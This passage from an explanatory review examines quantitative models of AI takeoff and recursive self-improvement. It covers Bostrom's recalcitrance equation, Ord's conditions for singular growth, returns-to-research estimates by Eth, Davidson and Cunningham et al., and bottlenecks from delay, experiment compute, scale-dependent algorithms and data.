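In Bostrom's model, the system's contribution can switch on suddenly at a threshold. People who expect continuous progress think AI will speed up AI research slightly before it speeds it up a lot. Martin added this to the equation:

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

The term cI is progress from human effort, as in Bostrom's example, and the rest of the equation is self-improvement. The function f(I) measures how much of its intelligence the system can usefully apply to improving itself, and rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to 1. I₀ is the starting level of intelligence, and I_AGI is the level at which f reaches one half. The parameter d sets how abruptly f rises, and s sets how powerful self-improvement is overall.

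| Setting | Result | Scenario it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | Exponential growth continues at its old rate | No takeoff |
| d infinite, s = 1 | Normal growth until the threshold, then a sudden bend towards infinity | Bostrom's, or Yudkowsky's hard takeoff |
| d low, s = 5 | Doublings get shorter in stages | Christiano's |
| d high, s = 0.1 | Self-improvement starts abruptly but capability climbs much more slowly | A jump followed by a slow takeoff |
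| f(I) divided by I | Growth moves to a faster exponential and stays there | Hanson's |

To reproduce Christiano's scenario, Martin set s = 5, c = 1, I₀ = 1 and I_AGI = 3, and scaled the result so that the normal doubling time was 23 years, about that of the world economy. With gradual self-improvement, the doublings took about nine years, then four years, then one year. The equation gives similar figures when d = 1 (ten years, then three years, then eleven months). Either way, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

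For a sudden start, Martin reports two doublings that take 23 years each, then one that takes about a year. The second should take closer to 14 years, because the system crosses the threshold of 3 between 2 and 4 and covers the remaining distance almost at once. Even with that correction, there is no doubling of intermediate length to give warning.

The model also supports Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff affects the world earlier. In one run, a system with gradual self-improvement (d = 0.5) reached the AGI level at time 1.5, while the system with a sudden start reached it only after time 2. But this comparison holds the threshold fixed. If self-improvement starts suddenly, today's systems might be closer to the threshold than they appear, since they would show little sign of it beforehand. Martin later accepted that this could cancel the effect or even reverse it.

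None of these versions can represent the number of actors, because they contain only one intelligence, I. *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs* begins to include others by letting an AI divide its effort between improving its own algorithms and earning money to buy hardware. In the simplest case, where the two inputs matter equally, the AI does best by spending half its effort on each, whatever the price of hardware. An AI that relies on trade in this way depends on progress in the wider economy. The post argues that a single winner would still be possible if leading projects kept their algorithms secret.

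### Why the equation cannot settle the dispute

On the second attempt, Martin found settings that reproduce Christiano's scenario. Other settings reproduce Yudkowsky's just as easily, so the match shows that the model is flexible but isn't evidence for Christiano's scenario.

Bostrom's original equation is even more flexible. *Superintelligence 6* calls it true by definition. Given any history of rising intelligence and any record of effort, one can divide effort by the rate of progress and call the result recalcitrance, so no history could contradict the equation unless someone had stated beforehand how recalcitrance would behave. The equation is useful because it makes disagreements precise. Believers in a hard takeoff have to say that recalcitrance stays low well past human level, and sceptics have to say where it rises and how steeply.

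Recalcitrance is hard to measure in advance. The natural method is to vary the effort and see how progress responds, but the response can be difficult to detect. *Superintelligence 6* looked at renewable energy, where public research funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis. Several measures of the technologies' progress showed surprisingly little relationship to the funding, and some were almost straight lines. This was a quick look at a few graphs, and research can take years to produce results, but recalcitrance was hard to estimate even with records of both effort and progress.

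Benthall instead tried to work out recalcitrance from theory, focusing on prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He modeled an ideal statistical reasoner that updates its beliefs as data arrive. It could improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. But its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without data, and to get data it has to interact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that changes to algorithms alone can't bring enough improvement to cause an intelligence explosion.

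The ceilings are real, but Benthall's argument doesn't show how far away they are. A system a million times slower than its hardware allows could improve enormously before reaching its ceiling. Benthall also leaves open how hard it would be to get more hardware and data, which he says depends on the system's surroundings. Economic models of research take a third approach, estimating returns from past data on researchers and results.

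### The choice of scale

Nobody agrees on how to put numbers on intelligence, which would be a problem even with perfect records of effort and progress. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* asks how much more intelligent a computer is than one that runs at half its speed. The faster computer can do twice as many calculations in the same time, which suggests that it is twice as intelligent. But it may be able to forecast the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead, which suggests that doubling the speed adds a fixed amount of intelligence.

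*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses chess to illustrate the problem. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of their underlying strength, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If chess programs gained 50 points every year, their ratings would rise linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, by a third every year. Both descriptions are correct, so it is misleading to say that chess AI improves "only linearly" without naming the scale.

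Changing the scale used to measure intelligence also changes recalcitrance. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, the same progress is a straight line. Effort still grows exponentially, so each further point on that scale takes exponentially more effort. Two people who agree about every event could therefore report different returns, one constant and the other steeply diminishing.

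Some conclusions still hold after the change. In Yudkowsky's example, the time the engineers experience is the logarithm of their speed, and both reach infinity on the same date. Ord shows that whenever a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Growth is singular if the times needed for every small gain, from the starting level to infinity, add up to a finite total. When the rate of change is kI², the total is 1/(k × I₀), which gives the same date as before. Exponential growth is not singular, because it takes infinitely many doublings to reach infinity and each takes equally long.

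A claim that AI progress has become "faster than exponential" could be true on one reasonable scale of intelligence and false on another. Ord's example is a system whose intelligence, I, grows at a rate of I × log(I). Its intelligence grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. On a logarithmic scale, the same system grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

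This example also shows a limitation of the four solutions above. They apply only when the rate of change is always some power of I, and in that case any growth faster than exponential is singular. Other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Ord thinks this kind is more likely, because singular growth would also require the time for each round of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero.

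The test for singular growth gives the same answer on two scales only if unlimited growth on one means unlimited growth on the other. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which goes to infinity as a system approaches perfection, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord warns that the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, works somewhat like the time between failures. It measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take people. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

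No one can apply the test directly to data either, because it depends on what happens all the way to infinity and every record is finite. If some measure of intelligence grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be accelerating on that scale. But those figures can fit both a curve that never reaches infinity and one that later steepens enough to reach it in a finite time.

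## When does AI-driven research speed itself up?

Economists estimate how hard research is becoming by comparing growth in the number of researchers with growth in what they produce. Charles Jones built a model around this comparison in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), and several recent models of AI takeoff apply it to AI software. Jones's model gives a condition under which AI research done by AI would keep speeding up, and researchers can estimate some of the numbers in that condition from past data.

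### Jones's model of research

In Jones's model, a technology of level A improves at the rate

dA/dt = d × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and the constant d sets their overall productivity. For AI, A is software efficiency, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually some of them work on the same idea or wait for each other, so λ is below 1. At 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 52%.

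The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, d × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed group of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.5, technology's growth rate with the same researchers halves each time A quadruples. Steady growth then requires a growing research workforce, which is the usual situation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors where stable progress has needed more and more research effort.

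The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, if the input grows at a steady rate. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power is available, K, and how efficiently the software uses it, so L becomes K × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

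dA/dt = d × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If K stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the rate falls. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

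(The letter r has another meaning in some of this literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise takes different values.)

The table shows what happens if β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 107% |
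| Time for the first ten doublings | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Time for the next ten | 15 months | 40 months | 111 months |
| Long-run result | Infinite after about 60 months | Exponential growth | Growth fades |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so even the fading case brings enormous change within five years. The cases look alike at first, as do the solutions to Bostrom's equation. The first three doublings take 11 months when r is 1.2 and 13 months when r is 0.8.

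The step from L to K × A treats better software like a larger workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. Its alternative model separates two ways AI can improve, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output AI gets from each unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and raising it is like adding more automated researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. A system that needed less computing every month but never learned to choose good research questions would improve only in efficiency.

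### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson made the best-known attempt to estimate r for AI in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the world's stock of chips stayed fixed. If better software were enough to sustain the loop, progress could accelerate without waiting for better chips and factories, whose long build times sceptics often cite. Rules based on counting chips would then miss the acceleration.

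Progress would probably be fast from the start. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a leading system can also run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that so many automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

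But the first such systems might be much less impressive. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this handicap to shrink quickly as software becomes more efficient.

They collected estimates of r from several fields to judge whether progress would then accelerate. All but the last come from the research group Epoch AI.

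| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision figure the most relevant of Epoch's estimates. Its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate also uses the number of people who wrote relevant papers as a measure of research effort, which ignores any change in how good the average researcher was. The figure for algorithms in general is rougher. It is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

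They then adjusted for what these estimates leave out. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less computing power, might plausibly double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the data come from years when the computing power available for experiments was growing.

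They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown. This seems a fair reading of uncertain evidence, but it depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are mostly judgement. Halving the computer vision estimate to account for fixed hardware, without adjusting it upwards first, would give an r of 0.7.

Eth and Davidson also point out that r has to fall eventually. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many different programs, and one of them must be the best. Once that program was found, more research would not help, and r would be zero. They see no reason for this limit to be just above human level. By their estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age thirty. Developers used close to 10^26 to train the largest AI systems in 2025, which suggests that AI could learn with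 far less computing than it uses now. If r is falling over time, an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, because r is more likely to still be above 1.

### How fast and how far it would go

Software can improve quickly in the first year after full automation even if r is below 1. In an example of Eth and Davidson's, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly pace of progress from software and hardware combined.

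If r is 3 instead, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. These figures assume that λ is 1, meaning that a million AI researchers working for a month achieve as much as one working for a million months. Duplicated effort lowers λ, which brings both cases closer to steady exponential growth. If r is 3 and λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, compared with 63% when λ is 1.

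The starting speed can matter more than r. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. Progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings about five years of progress at the recent rate. The second year brings about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden estimated the total gain. Their model lets r fall as software approaches its limits, because a constant r above 1 would always lead to infinite gains. The result depends on the initial boost from automating research, the value of r at that time, and how much room for improvement remains. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would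 compress more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including progress from growing computing power.

These odds are for something much more limited than the infinite growth in the simple equation. Making three years of progress in one year would still be very disruptive, particularly if it began with AI that could already do all the work of an AI company. But that gain is smaller than the one in Eth and Davidson's example of a fast start that fades, so "explosion" and "fizzle" are poor guides to how much progress would happen in the first year.

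### Several loops at once

A software-only loop leaves out how different kinds of research help each other. For instance, better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026), an economics working paper, extends the Jones model to a network of research sectors. In the extended model, growth can accelerate even if no sector could sustain acceleration alone.

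The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each figure is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the rate of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| On the rate of chip improvement | +0.4% | +0.8% |

When software alone gets 1% better, it improves only 0.8% faster. Its rate of improvement rises less than its level, so its percentage growth declines. The same is true of chips. But if both get 1% better, each improves 1.2% faster, because it gains 0.8% from its own progress and 0.4% from the other's. Percentage growth then rises in both.

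The figure of 1.2 is the largest eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix of inputs without changing their proportions. Here, the mix is equal improvements in software and chips. In general, the condition for acceleration is that the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix is above 1. For a single technology, the matrix has one entry, 1 + λ − β, and the condition becomes r > 1.

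When two technologies each fall short of 1 alone, the condition is that the product of the two cross-effects must be greater than the product of the two shortfalls. In the example, the cross-effects are 0.4 each and the shortfalls are 0.2 each, so the products are 0.16 and 0.04 and the condition is met. If the cross-effects were only 0.1 each, their product would be 0.01 and growth would fade. Growth would also fade if better chips helped software research but better software did nothing for chips, however large the one-way effect was.

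Chips might contribute a lot to such a network. In earlier work, Davidson estimated that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, and about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson caution that both figures may be too high, because manufacturers also cut costs through practice and larger production runs.

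Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with just 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as the automation of further tasks advanced fast enough, but how fast it will advance is one of the main points in dispute.

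The same reasoning applies to companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that when they share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if none of its members is. The invented table illustrates this if "software" and "chips" are read as two rival companies that learn from each other's published work. If they stopped publishing, progress in both would fade. Measurements at one company could therefore show a weak loop while the field was already accelerating.

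### How strong is the loop today?

The condition on r assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet the case. Cunningham and eight co-authors, in their September 2026 paper, derive a condition that also covers partial automation. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.)

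A diagram of arrows can represent AI research. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find more efficient algorithms. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, and the loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in efficiency made AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability made algorithms improve 0.3% faster, the loop's strength would be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

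After some rearrangement, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same λ/β as before. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubled research effort, the other two quantities would multiply to 1, and the condition would be the same as Eth and Davidson's.

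Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take efficiency to be tripling each year. Research staff at leading companies and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Their formula defines capability as the exponential of the ECI, so this is a response of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, which may not be true if some algorithms work well only at large scale.

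They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, which is how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point, so they calculate how large it would have to be for AI-driven research to speed itself up. With the other two quantities at 1 and 6.5, it would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

The threshold also makes sense without the formula. Gaining one ECI point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. When the return to research is 1, maintaining the same percentage growth rate after that gain takes about 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore add at least that much effort to keep progress from slowing, unless people add staff or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if the switch had made its research about 15% more productive.

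For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey for the documentation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

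### Why the 9% could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only 4% per point.

The 9% figure is also based on the assumption that a gain in people's productivity produces an equal gain in research. But companies spend much of their research budget on computing for experiments, and making staff more productive doesn't increase the supply of chips. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds to each input in proportion to its share of spending, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

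However, 9% is an average over a period when the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, productivity would have grown 19% per point over those eight, which is above the threshold.

Companies are also giving AI a larger role in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This matters because the missing quantity can also be estimated by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of the value of better AI relative to more AI. Cunningham and colleagues put this measure at 0.15 to 0.3, based on research from 2023. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have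 to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the measure is 0.3, and all of it if the measure is 0.15. No company has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

The 15% threshold could move too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and the surge in AI coding suggests that effort has been growing faster. The comparison between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. METR's measurements inside Anthropic are more direct evidence of how much AI is helping.

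Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

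The acceleration could be narrow in another sense, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve most readily at work whose results are easy for a computer to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then keep getting better at making AI more efficient, while improving much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. On their account, the acceleration in algorithmic efficiency would sustain itself without necessarily speeding up economic growth.

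## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

Most models of AI-driven research assume continuous feedback, with each improvement in AI immediately speeding up research. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the system can help find the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Including it in the mathematics makes it much harder for growth to reach infinity at a finite date.

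### Delay

When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker, the howl also builds up in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume jumps about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. The steps in AI development are usually much longer. Ord's examples range from seconds for improving the software tools around a model, to months for improving how companies train models, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips.

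Let Tₙ be the time the nth pass around the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that

growth is singular if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The first condition means that infinitely many passes must fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. The second means that the total gain must grow beyond any limit, though each gain can be small.

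Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time is infinite, so growth is never singular, however much each pass adds. If they instead take a year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months, and capability reaches infinity in that time even if each pass adds only one point.

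The speed explosion, in which each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version that reaches infinity after four years. The table compares this with a case in which no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Doubling | Length without a floor | Complete after | Length with a floor | Complete after |
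|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5th | About 6 weeks | 3.88 years | 3 months | 4 years |
| 10th | About 34 hours | Just under 4 years | 3 months | 5.25 years |
| Long-run result | Infinite at 4 years | | 16-fold growth a year | |

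The two cases are identical for almost four years. After that, the case with a floor settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. Its chips run at 32 times their original speed after four years and 512 times after five.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still accelerate if each pass brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each pass adds the square of its current level. Capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then above three million, which takes one year if each pass takes three months. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same, so a shrinking doubling time does not show that capability will become infinite in a finite time.

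Ord finds it more plausible that each pass would bring a similar percentage gain. He describes how an explosion might then unfold:

- At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth accelerates.
- The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
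- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The feedback loop could level off below the highest intelligence possible. Even the best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far below the best system that could run on the same computing power. An intelligence explosion could also stall before reaching these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

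*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion about delay with a different model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease:

R = χa ÷ σ

The variable a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. If a is 6, half the benefit survives and σ is 2, then R is 1.5. When R is above 1, an extra gain in capability leads to a larger one later.

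A delay of τ (tau) limits the growth rate of extra gains to ln(R)/τ, but doesn't affect whether R is above 1. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the gains can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers and chips a company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the delay or raise R.

The model also assumes that research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of current methods, so R eventually falls below 1. A scientific breakthrough could move that limit and start another period of acceleration. The table gives the results for several strengths of feedback, all with a six-month delay.

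| Feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These results are illustrative, because although expert surveys guided the choice of 24 years in the first row, nobody has measured the feedback strength. When a is 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than with no feedback, even though R never rises above 1. When a is 15, the last stage is shorter than a single six-month delay, because earlier gains have already made research extremely fast.

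Delay therefore limits the speed of the loop without preventing acceleration, and the limit could be very high. Ord warns that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, without changing the shape of the curve.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a company had a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing, for example through better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits the whole process. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the research effort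 from a fixed stock of chips.

For an explosion driven by software alone, the usual condition on returns to research applies if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which seems unlikely.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies can easily replace staff with computing, they should buy much more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. The first version of their equation is

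ln(research computing ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution. The estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and labour good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing. As companies train larger models, a test at close to full size needs more computing too, so Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by the computing used for training. This adds a term for training computing to the equation. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

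The versions differ because they use different prices to explain the same trend, which is that salaries took a falling share of research spending. The first version uses the price of raw computing, which fell a lot relative to wages, so the trend looks like companies switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the cost of a near-full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies kept spending more on experiments even as these became relatively more expensive, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

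Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices in another way.

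Much depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed reduction in experiment size wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests could relax the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also leaves open whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

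Companies also need enough chips to run the systems they develop. *Recursive Criticality* illustrates this by assuming that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI and that supply grows about 28% a year. In its scenario where a is 3, software takes about 12 years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. Chips cause no delay if supply is already eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives. If supply is only twice what AGI needs, the transition takes nearly 16 years. The assumed growth rate is pessimistic by current standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would produce a hundredfold increase in about four years.

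If the second estimate is right, a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent software alone from sustaining acceleration, and further acceleration would depend on how quickly companies got more chips. If the first is right, the shortage would only slow progress.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from using more computing. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it needed to predict text as accurately.

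Most of the improvements tested made less than a twofold difference. Together they gave less than a tenfold gain, and other known innovations are estimated to add less than another factor of ten. That leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

The researchers' explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as models grow. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type of neural network called the LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher level that took more computing to reach. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2017, they estimated the advantage at about 77-fold.

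Another such change was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, which replaced an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 scale, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the 2023 figures rely on a long extrapolation.

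If this is right, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because part of the measured improvement each year came from running existing algorithms at larger scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results imply that efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. Their own calculation uses a threefold rate and gives a return to research of 1, but at 1.5-fold a year the return would be about 0.4.

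Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether algorithms could still drive a takeoff if total computing stayed constant. The small-scale rate may be too pessimistic for judging this, because computing would stay constant at today's enormous level. At that level, a new design that works better at scale could bring a large gain immediately, although automated researchers would still have to find it.

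AI researchers limited to small experiments could miss some algorithmic improvements. The Transformer's advantage was already visible in small models, but the Chinchilla rule is about as efficient as the earlier rule at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, and pulls ahead only in larger models. This dependence on scale would delay a software explosion, and could prevent one if most of the remaining improvements become apparent only in training runs larger than existing chips allow.

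### Data

In models of AI progress, "algorithmic progress" often means whatever improvement is left after accounting for computing power. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this label is misleading because much of that improvement comes from better training data. Millidge counts only a few recent algorithmic advances with a massive effect, chiefly mid-training (an extra stage of training) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both depend heavily on good datasets. Other technical improvements, such as better ways to divide work between parts of a network, mattered far less than better data in Millidge's view.

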